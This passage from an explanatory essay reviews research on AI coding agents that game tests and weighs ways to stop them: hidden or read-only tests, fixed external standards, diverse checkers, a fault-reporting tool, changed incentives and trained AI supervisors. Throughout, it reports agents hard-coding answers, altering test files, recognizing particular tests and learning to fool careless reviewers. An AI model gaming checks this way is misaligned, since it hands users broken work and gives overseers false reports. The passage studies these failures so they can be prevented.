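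When a model has learned the wrong goal in training, the natural remedy is more varied training. Moving the coin from its usual place in a few training levels was enough to correct the CoinRun agents. For a programming model, the equivalent would be to include tasks with faulty tests and reward the model for reporting the fault. Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed something like this. More varied training would do little for a company whose sub-agents are each pursuing a badly defined part of the job. A model could also learn to recognize only the kinds of fault that the developer thought to include.

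### Tests the agent cannot change

Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests, which reduced successful cheating almost to zero. But the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks, because they could not use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance and blocked the cheating method Claude Opus 4.1 used most, though agents could still write code that recognized particular tests.

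A company can combine these approaches by letting the agent work with one set of tests and keeping another hidden, as SpecBench does. The hidden set acts as a fixed external standard, which also guards against the slow decline that follows when people judge this year's results by last year's. The set stays independent only while the agent learns nothing from it. If the company shows the agent ten failed tests a month from a hidden set of 100, the agent could see all of them within ten months.

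Steinhardt's 2023 proposals, based on comparisons with other complex systems, include avoiding runaway feedback. Suppose the billing agent writes its own tests and the company trains it on the results. Easier tests bring higher scores, so training favors agents that write easier tests, and each round makes the next round's tests easier still. A fixed external standard breaks this loop because the agent cannot lower it to raise its score.

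He also suggests training models to stop pursuing a variety of goals after a certain point, in the hope that they will learn to have limited aims in general. The billing agent might fix the faults on an agreed list and hand the work back, instead of continuing to raise the pass rate. The closest available evidence comes from ImpossibleBench, where allowing one submission instead of several lowered the average cheating rate by five percentage points but also lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by three. The benefit is modest, and limiting a model's attempts doesn't show that it can learn limited aims.

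Steinhardt argues for diverse systems because different models are less likely to share a fault. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both, compared with 10 percent if the checkers are copies that make identical mistakes. The two Gemini models in Gomez's study cheated persistently, which is a reason not to rely on one family of models. But diversity won't help against proxy gaming if the company rewards every checker for approving code that passes the tests. Steinhardt also acknowledges that AI systems with different goals might compete and together produce worse outcomes.

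He also says developers should start with strong oversight when building a system, since a model that first learns to fool careless reviewers could improve its deception as the reviewers get better. He compares this to a low dose of antibiotics, which lets the most resistant bacteria survive. He would also have developers build large systems gradually from small ones that are already safe, and not build some systems at all. Hendrycks agrees about starting small but warns that a safe system may stop being safe when it grows. SpecBench supports his warning, at least for programming. The worst gap was 21 points in projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000.

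Steinhardt presents no experiments to support these proposals. The advice to start with strong oversight is also hard to follow when an agent writes more code than anyone can read, which is why companies rely on tests.

### Changing incentives instead of pushing against them

In the textbook, Hendrycks argues that complex systems often have stable states to which they return after a disturbance. In 1989 Mexico City restricted which days people could drive according to their license plates. Emissions fell at first but later rose above their earlier level, because many people bought a second car, often an old one that polluted more. The Netherlands instead built an extensive network of cycle paths from the 1970s on, and by 2018 people there made about 27 percent of their trips by bicycle. Hendrycks recommends changing the conditions that make a state stable, as the Dutch did, rather than repeatedly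 pushing a system away from it.

He calls his account of the stable states in his examples "largely speculative," and notes that flat land also helped the Dutch. His advice still gives a testable prediction for the billing agent. Banning it from editing tests should lead it to cheat in some other way, while a change that makes honest work easier should last.

Gomez's results partly support the prediction. With the written policy alone, agents wrote answers into the code in 12 attempts, down from 50, and altered the test files in 23, down from 35. Both kinds of cheating fell, so the agents did not just switch from one to the other. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cheated more often with either the policy or the reporting tool alone than with neither. Prohibition worked better than the Mexican example would suggest, but adding a legitimate way out worked even better.

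However, the reporting tool changed the agents' options but not what the company rewarded. If the billing agent's budget or further training still depends on passing tests, it might learn to ignore the tool. The more direct remedy is to reward the agent for finding faulty tests and judge its work by billing errors. That would also help if one sub-agent is serving the tests at the expense of the rest, provided the company can trace each error to the sub-agent that caused it.

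### Supervision during the work

The textbook calls for constant supervision, which is hard to provide because, by the book's own account, people are unreliable and AI agents will probably act too fast for people to approve each decision. Hendrycks therefore suggests that AI systems might oversee other AI systems, though this would carry its own risks.

Shen and colleagues built a supervisor of this kind for agents that search for information. Their main example of drift is an agent that keeps searching for details about a film after it has found the actress it needs. The supervisor is a language model that reads the record of the agent's work, estimates whether an intervention would make a difference, and writes one if so.

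To train the supervisor, the researchers return to earlier points in a task, try several interventions and compare the results with what happens without one. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time if left alone, and four interventions change its success rate to 90, 70, 50 and 10 percent. The changes average 25 points in size, and the supervisor learns from this figure how much is at stake at that moment. Training then reinforces the interventions that led to 90 and 70 percent, because they did better than the 54 percent average of all five results.

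Across seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor raised a single agent's score by 1.84 points, and a trained one raised it by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task. In a team of agents with five roles, the trained supervisor improved the results by 5.34 points, but the untrained one made them worse, so simply adding an overseer can do harm. The experiment measured success and not drift alone, so some of the trained supervisor's benefit may have come from a second model's help with the questions.

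This supervisor learned from whether the final answers were right, which is easy to check for the questions in the experiment. The billing company has no such measure, or it would have used it instead of the tests. If the company trained a supervisor on test results, the supervisor would learn to steer the agent back to the tests whenever the agent stopped to look at the invoices.
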